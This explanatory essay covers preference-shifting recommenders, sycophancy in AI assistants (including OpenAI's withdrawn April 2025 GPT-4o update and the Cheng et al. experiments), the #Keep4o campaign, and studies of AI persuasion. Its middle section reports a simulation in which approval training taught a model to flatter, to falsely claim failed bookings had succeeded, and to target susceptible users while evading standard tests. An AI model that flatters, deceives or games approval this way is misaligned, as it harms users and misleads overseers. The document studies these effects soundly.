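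The company also needs something to compare these tastes with. The paper uses the taste each person started with and the taste they would have developed under random recommendations. The recommender is then rewarded for choices that suit these two tastes as well as the person's current one.

This could reverse the result in the ten-day example. Suppose the videos in the last eight days are worth only 0.2 a day by her original taste. The shifting strategy then scores 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.4 by that taste and 7.2 + 2.4 = 9.6 in total, while serving her present taste scores 6 + 6 = 12.

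Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. The table shows how much value each recommender provided, as judged by each of the three tastes:

| Recommender | Current taste | Starting taste | Taste after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded over the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Rewarded over the long run, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

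The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by people's initial preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, though few companies would accept it voluntarily. The reduction was about 14% when the recommender trained on the estimated model of people, which is closer to what a company could do.

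These numbers show that the method can work, but they don't show that real recommenders behave this way. The researchers designed simulated people whose tastes a recommender could gain by changing, and they trained the penalized recommender on the same scores that they used to judge it. Random recommendations are also an odd substitute for life without a recommender, since nobody picks music at random from a catalogue. The penalty also applies to changes that people welcome. The runner's clicks could have been exactly the same if her two dull days had introduced her to jazz and she had come to love it.

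### Whose preferences should count?

To tell good shifts from bad ones, a company needs to decide whose judgement counts. The 2024 paper compares eight possible standards and finds problems with all of them. One of its examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. If it stops, he loses interest again. Three of the standards give these instructions:

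| Whose judgement counts | Bob isn't a believer yet | Bob is already a believer |
|---|---|---|
| His earlier self | Show him nothing | Keep him a believer |
| His later self | Make him a believer | Keep him a believer |
| Every self he could become | Show him nothing | Show him nothing |

Relying on the earlier self protects Bob only if he starts using the system before he becomes a believer. If he already believes, the system would pull him back whenever he started to lose interest. This standard can also make people miserable. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

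If a system is judged by whether users approve of it afterwards, they may approve only because of what the system did to them. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she ends up more satisfied if it soothes her worries about health than if it keeps encouraging her to eat well. Alice is truly satisfied at the end, but when she made the request she would have been horrified by this outcome. Training an assistant on people's approval after they have seen its answers comes close to judging it this way.

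Scoring each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, as engagement training roughly does, doesn't help him either. The first conspiracy video loses 100 points, but each later one adds 100, so converting him produces a net gain from the third video on.

A safer standard lets the system act only if every self the person could become would be at least as happy with the result as with no system at all. No possible self would then consider itself worse off, but any one of them could veto almost any action. A therapy chatbot might have to do nothing for a client who distrusts therapy, even if he would later be grateful for its help.

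Carroll and colleagues also point out that we may judge a case differently when the story behind it changes, even if the numbers stay the same. Suppose Bob finds exercise videos tedious, but after watching a few he becomes a keen swimmer and wants more of them. Most people would be happy for him. So a formula that uses only ratings or clicks can't determine whether a shift was good. Someone also has to consider what the content was and how it changed the person.

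### Don't teachers and friends do this too?

Almost everything people learn can change what they want, whether it comes from a music teacher, a friend or a novel. People would miss a lot if their tastes never changed after the age of twelve. Carroll and colleagues agree, and note that influence may be the main benefit of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. This is a good reason not to aim for zero influence.

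It is a weaker defence of systems that maximize clicks. A friend who takes the runner to a jazz concert probably hopes she will enjoy it, and the runner knows what the friend is trying to do. A recommender trained on total clicks would favour whatever changes in her tastes raise clicks, whether or not she would welcome them, and she might never notice. Advertisers also try to change what people want in order to make money, but they can't usually adjust their message to each person's reactions dozens of times a day.

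One compromise is to let people ask for the change. If the runner writes "help me get into jazz", she has agreed to the change before her tastes shift, and the company can ask her in six months whether she is glad. This wouldn't help Bob once he is a believer, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories and be pleased to get them.

### Do real recommenders do this?

Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, often to raise long-term engagement, so the incentive isn't purely hypothetical. But a system can also raise long-term engagement by getting better at serving the tastes people already have, so higher engagement doesn't prove that it has changed anyone's taste.

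In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences happens in practice. Their 2024 paper cites clickbait as a documented kind of influence that fits the theory, but clickbait mainly affects whether people trust a feed rather than what they enjoy. The X experiment is closer to evidence of changed preferences, since people's opinions changed. But the accounts they followed also changed what they were shown, which doesn't necessarily mean their tastes changed.

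Krauth explains that such effects are hard to measure because outside researchers usually can't change a platform's recommender, and a company that experiments with its own recommender may lose revenue.

In a convincing test, researchers would randomly assign some users to a recommender trained on long-term engagement and others to one trained on the next click. After six months, both groups would get the same unpersonalized selection, with no predicted ratings, and say how much they enjoyed what they chose. If the difference between the groups disappeared at once, it probably came from what the recommenders had offered them. If, three months later, the long-term engagement group still preferred the kinds of content that earn the most clicks, the recommender had probably changed their tastes. The researchers could also ask everyone at the start which new interests they would like to develop,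 and compare the answers with the interests they ended up with.

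## What happens when an assistant learns from its users' approval?

The runner gave her assistant a thumbs-up after it dropped its advice to rest for a week and offered a compromise. If the company trains its next model on ratings like hers, that model may learn to give in when people object. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted.

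Experiments show that people trust and prefer sycophantic answers, even when those answers make them less willing to make up after a quarrel. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it was too sycophantic. Training on users' ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI's published explanation does not prove this.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that this version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

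OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also used fresher data and changed the memory feature, which lets the model draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

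An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 in users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The company adds the ratings to the main score at half weight. A separate change to memory makes the flattering answer seem more helpful, which raises its main score by 0.1.

| Changes made | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
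|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ratings added | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Memory changed | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The flattering answer beats the honest one only when both changes are made, so an engineer who tested each change separately would have seen no reason to worry.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI knows what it changed, which tests it ran and when it reversed the update, but it is less certain about the cause and calls part of its explanation an "early assessment". It thinks the changes may have combined to increase sycophancy and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The most direct test of the ratings' effect would have been to retrain the model without them and compare the two versions, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

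OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, whereas the later account presents them as an additional signal in this update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for years. Both accounts could be accurate if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way.

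Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o may not have solved the whole problem. In March, before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation.

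### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a randomized comparison with the old version, the users who tried the new one seemed to like it.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* gives a more critical account from the same investigation, whose reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. It says that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but others overruled the team because the A/B test showed that users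 kept coming back.

The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and how much people use the model. A model that learns to get more thumbs-ups by flattering people will also look better in a test that counts thumbs-ups. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but it was vague, and the company had to weigh it against favourable numbers from real users.

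Ratings also appeal to companies because they cost nothing, while paid raters are expensive, and because satisfied users are good for business. A company that ignored the ratings would also miss many useful complaints.

### How often do assistants take the user's side?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They gave the models 11,587 requests and statements and used a language model to judge whether each answer affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

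On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, measured in percentage points rather than as a relative increase. The Decoder reports that humans affirmed the user 39% of the time and that the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher. On general requests for advice, the average gap was 48 points, so the models affirmed users about 87% of the time. A relative increase of 49% would have taken them only to 58%.

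These rates include only answers that clearly took a side. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 answers to general requests. The models usually agreed with the user when they took a side, but they often didn't take one.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, and the models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases. On statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the user 47% of the time.

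The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which are now old. The figures are good evidence that sycophancy was common across the industry, but they don't show how sycophantic the newest models are.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where most Reddit users had thought the person in their position was wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The researchers randomly assigned them either a sycophantic model or one that didn't take their side.

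Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after sycophantic answers, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
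| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, probably because people already had firm views about them. Still, a single conversation made people about 25% more certain that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In messages to the other person, 75% of those who received critical answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones.

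People also rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the model more. In the first and third experiments, they were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic model as objective or fair. This may be the most worrying finding, because someone who mistakes agreement for impartial judgment has little reason to ask for a second opinion.

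People trusted a reply labelled as AI-written less than the same reply labelled as human-written, but the two affected their judgement about equally. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to their judgement either, so the harm seems to have come from the agreement itself.

The experiments had no neutral group because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. The experiments compared only affirmation with criticism, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologize. The researchers also heard only one side of each real conflict, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later made up with the other person.

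### Would a friend have been more honest?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, because people flatter each other too and strangers on Reddit have less reason than friends to be tactful. Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic and less useful (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

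Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single comparison group is ideal, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They compared assistants with people who had no stake in the conflict because users often expect an assistant to be impartial. Their findings also held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit users. They agree that nobody knows whether the gap would be larger or smaller if the comparison were with friends.

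Meng's objection applies mainly to the comparison between models and humans. Even if friends were just as flattering as models, the experiments would still show that a flattering answer makes people less willing to apologize than a critical one. As for empathy, the results on style suggest that an assistant can be warm without taking the user's side.

### Training on simulated users

The experiments show that people reward sycophancy, but not what happens when a model trains on those rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to test this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. In each round, the researchers trained the model on conversations with especially good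 or bad ratings, then collected new conversations.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted support for it.
- When a booking tool failed, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
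- In political conversations, it agreed with users however extreme their views were.

The researchers then made only some of the simulated therapy users susceptible, so that only those users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while treating almost everyone else properly.

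Suppose ordinary users approve of honest advice 90% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while susceptible users approve of honest advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that is honest with everyone gets 88.8% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 11.6%. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and is honest with the rest gets 90%. Training on approval pushes the model towards this last behaviour, even though it gets only 1.2 percentage points more approval than being honest with everyone.

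Ordinary tests may miss such a model, because it behaves well in 98% of conversations. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with a user group in which 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original.

The problem was also difficult to fix. Adding safety examples (up to 75% of the training data) did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could give a company false confidence. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some cases. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about the failure and started discouraging people from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

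This is evidence that approval training can make an assistant behave harmfully, but not that any company's assistant does so. The simulated users were cruder than real people, and the researchers designed situations in which harmful answers would get good ratings. In the main therapy experiment, the descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, although the model also learned to target them without this hint. The same problems appeared in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those are small by current standards. A company would also combine users' ratings with other reward signals, as OpenAI did.

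### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

Users can also pressure a company directly. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic (Lin, 2025, *Your 5 is Not My 4o*). Many users were furious. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

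OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update and these users were asking for a different version, so it would be unfair to treat the whole campaign as a demand for flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most users thought.

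Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts over eight months and found a similar mixture of attachment, doubts about the replacement and complaints about how OpenAI managed the change. Wu describes another dispute in September 2025, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen.

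In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners disputed that figure, arguing that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). Their objection is fair, since defaults affect what people choose, but it doesn't show how many would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been equally easy to find.

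This time OpenAI didn't give way. On February 28, more than thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside its San Francisco headquarters. By October 11, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, and some campaigners were asking OpenAI only to publish the model's weights or promise not to delete them. Developers can still use two dated versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI will shut them down on January 14, 2027.

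OpenAI also faced pressure in the opposite direction. 量子位 reports that families began suing the company in August 2025, and that seven more lawsuits in November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions in long conversations. People who love a model and people it may have harmed can be responding to the same trait, so a company can't decide whether to keep that trait by counting supporters.

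### What OpenAI changed

After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality and other behaviour as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testers' opinions, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates.

Later models reflect some of these concerns. Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But the company says requests from GPT-4o's supporters directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users' approval therefore influenced the later models through staff decisions, whatever part ratings played in training.

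Separate controls for warmth make sense if warmth and agreement are distinct, as Cheng and colleagues' results suggest. But they could still increase sycophancy if the model learns to express warmth by agreeing. OpenAI would need to test each setting for sycophancy, not only the default.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the April update gives a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version or the one that replaced it, so outsiders can't tell how much the reversal helped. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require measurements like theirs before a model is released. Such a test would also need cases in which the user is right, because a model that criticizes everyone would get a perfect score on Reddit posts whose writers were all at fault, even though it would be a terrible adviser.

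### Why keep the thumbs?

OpenAI still considers users' ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users ask far more kinds of questions than testers can think of, and they notice when an answer doesn't solve their problem. User feedback had helped the update pass its tests, but once many more people were using it after the April release, their feedback helped OpenAI recognize its mistake.

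A rating is more informative when the user can check the answer. If the runner asks for help with a spreadsheet formula and it fails, her thumbs-down is good evidence that the answer was wrong. If she asks whether she was right to shout at her running partner, her thumbs-up mostly shows that she liked the answer. A company could use the first kind of rating in training and have someone read the conversation when it receives the second kind, if the user has agreed to this.

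In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. For that to help, the company would have to wait until the consequences had appeared, such as a month after the quarrel, and then ask people whether the advice had helped. Counting how many people return wouldn't work, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the model that flattered them.

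The company should assign users to versions of the model at random and survey people who have stopped using it, since those who stay are more likely to be pleased. It would also need many answers to detect harm to a small group. Suppose a new version lowers satisfaction from 80% to 30% among the 2% of users who are susceptible and changes nothing for anyone else. Overall satisfaction falls by only one point, to 79%. Detecting that drop with 80% probability would take about 26,000 answers per version, and if 2% of people respond, the company would have to ask 1.3 million people for each. A company of OpenAI's size could do this, but it would learn more by looking separately at people who seem vulnerable.

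Users can misjudge an assistant's help even when asked about it later. Someone whose assistant convinced him that he was right may still be grateful after a month if he never heard the other person's side. Training a model directly on long-term satisfaction could also reward it for changing what satisfies people, an incentive that recommenders share. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and didn't find much more harm than with one or two, but the training was too unstable for this result to be reassuring. For now, it would be safer to use long-term satisfaction to decide whether to release a model than to train on it.

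## Do assistants change what people write, say and believe?

A sycophantic assistant pushes each person further towards what they already think. An assistant can also pull many people in the same direction if it keeps offering them the same opinions or phrases. Experiments show that one-sided writing suggestions change what people write and, to a smaller extent, the opinions they report afterwards. Chatbots that argue openly can change opinions more, at least for a while. But a chatbot that slipped arguments into people's everyday conversations for eight weeks had very little effect.

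### An assistant with an opinion

Suppose the runner is writing to her council about closing a road for a race. Whenever she pauses, her email program suggests the next words in grey, and she can press a key to accept them. If the suggestions always favour closing the road, her letter may express more enthusiasm than she feels, and she may also become more enthusiastic herself.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an assistant changes what people write and believe, using GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A randomly chosen third wrote alone. The others got suggestions from the model, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

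People who wrote without an assistant argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people whose assistant opposed it were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures are probably odds ratios, because they come from a logistic regression. If so, the favourable assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, not to the 57% that "about twice as likely" would suggest.

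The writers' own opinions moved less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

Some people probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the assistant had a larger effect on the posts of people who wrote quickly. But it still had about half as much effect on the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on the task. Most people also wrote much of their posts themselves, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant.

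Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. The researchers made the slant very strong, with 86% of the full sentences it suggested supporting the chosen side. The experiment therefore shows what a biased assistant could do, but doesn't show what ordinary assistants do.

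### Warnings that didn't help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, ran two more experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some got a model's suggestions in favour of testing, and some read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. On a five-point scale, people who got suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's view than those who wrote alone. The list had a smaller effect, so learning new arguments can't be the whole explanation. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who saw the suggestions but never accepted one.

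In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted towards the assistant's position, while those of people who wrote alone didn't change. Most of those who used the assistant called it reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

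Warning some people about the bias before they started did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others about it straight afterwards. Williams-Ceci suggests three possible reasons why slanted writing changes opinions: people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or more easily recall the arguments they have just used. If any of these is right, a warning beforehand will do little unless it changes what people write.

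Warnings do seem to work for some other tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified tissue samples with a biased AI's recommendations and later without them. Warning them about AI errors made them less likely to keep making the AI's mistakes. People who are warned can examine the tissue more closely, but they have nothing similar to check when deciding whether felons should vote.

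Nobody knows yet how long the shift in opinions lasts, or whether it grows with repeated use. Even a small, temporary shift could matter if, as Science News points out in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, many people use the same biased model.

### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

A model can favour some content without being instructed to. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group in each country got suggestions from GPT-4o. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

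The researchers used software to score how similar the texts were, with a maximum score of 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country. This homogenisation of language is much like the homogenisation that recommenders can cause in what people buy.

The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' more than the reverse. The two groups' texts became more similar by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions, and by 0.12 when only the Americans had them.

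The suggestions affected style as well as subject matter. The researchers trained a program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written each leave request, since these requests gave people little reason to mention food or festivals. The program was right 82.9% of the time when people wrote without suggestions but only 60% when they wrote with them, which is little better than guessing. Indians who wrote about Diwali also gave fewer details when they used suggestions. One participant who wrote alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one who used suggestions mentioned family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

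These results are less certain than the statistics suggest. Agarwal and colleagues compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic and treated the thousands of pairs as separate observations, although each text appeared in dozens of pairs.

They also conclude that the suggestions sped up Americans' writing more than Indians', but that depends on the measure. Indians' average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds and Americans' from 232 to 161, and the difference between these reductions could be due to chance. The Americans' advantage appears only in speed per accepted suggestion, which is a person's total writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people write 0.4 words a second, and one accepts three suggestions while the other accepts six, the second scores half as much. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score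 lower even if the suggestions helped them just as much.

### From writing to speech

People may also start using a model's words when no assistant is present. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura and colleagues, 2024) analysed over a million hours of recorded speech and found that, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, there was a measurable shift in people's spontaneous use of words typical of ChatGPT.

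Time trends like this are weaker evidence than experiments because there is no group of similar people who lived through the same years without ChatGPT. Suppose people used a word 8 times per million words in 2020, 10 times in 2021, 12 times in 2022 and 20 times in 2024. The word was already gaining 2 uses a year before ChatGPT, and if that trend had continued, it would have reached 16 by 2024. ChatGPT could then explain at most 4 of the 8 uses gained since 2022, but a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 8 to it.

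Those 4 could have other causes too. Different kinds of people may have started recording podcasts, or the word may have become fashionable for unrelated reasons. Some speakers may also be reading scripts that ChatGPT wrote, which would be a change in writing rather than in how they talk.

Phrases that were already common are even harder to trace. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives "sounds good" as an example of a phrase spreading from predictive text and chatbots into conversation, but people said it long before either existed. An experiment could randomly give some people an assistant that favours certain unusual words, then compare how often people with and without it use those words in conversation a month later.

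### How a small bias grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tracked a bias as it passed from people to an AI model and then to new people. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

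The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on new sets, half of them sad, it classified 65% as "more sad", a bias of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 in the answers it was trained on.

The model amplified the bias because the answers it was trained on were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, so the faces were an unreliable guide to the next answer, and leaning towards the more common answer helped the model predict it. In the extreme case, the faces are no help in predicting the answers, and 53% of the answers are "more sad". A model that always answers "more sad" will then match 53% of them, while one that gives that answer at random 53% of the time will match only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%. When the researchers trained a model on random labels with this 3-point bias, it answered "more sad" every time. A model trained on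 accurate labels with the same bias didn't amplify it.

In the last step, 50 new people judged sets of faces, saw the model's answer for each set and could then change their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they started working with the model, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the final block of trials. These figures include only the answers people gave before they saw the model's answer for the same set, so people had learned the bias and weren't just copying the model.

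For comparison, another group saw the first 50 people's answers and then judged new sets themselves. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, so they didn't significantly amplify the bias. The researchers showed these people's answers to new participants in place of the model's. They also swapped the labels for some participants, presenting the model as a person or the people as an AI:

| Source of the answers | Described as | Rise in "more sad" answers |
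|---|---|---|
| Model | AI | 6.4 points |
| Model | A person | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

The model's stronger bias and the label "AI" both seem to have contributed. People also changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% when a person did.

The experiment ran the loop only once, without training a second model on the more biased answers, so it doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

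People can learn accuracy from a model in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their average error was 15.0 points when they worked alone and 13.5 with an algorithm that was always correct. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had equally large effects.

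Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Before seeing these pictures, people asked to pick the likely financial manager from six faces chose a white man 32% of the time. Afterwards, they did so 38% of the time. There was no such change in a group that was shown abstract patterns instead.

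### What a chatbot can do in one conversation

Chatbots are also very good at persuading people through argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, human persuaders from the general public raised agreement by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3. AI raised agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

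The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mainly from how quickly it can produce information. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 almost at once. When limited to human speed and length, the AI was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims predicted persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

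Conversations with AI also led people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to professional canvassers with charity fundraising experience.

Most of the effect on opinions faded, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. That remaining 0.4 could be due to chance.

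*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a chatbot can only persuade people who talk with it about politics, and in these studies the researchers arranged those conversations.

### Eight weeks of hints

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service on current models and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups for another eight weeks.

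One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
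|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade its users. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never came across the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to make the topic come up more often.

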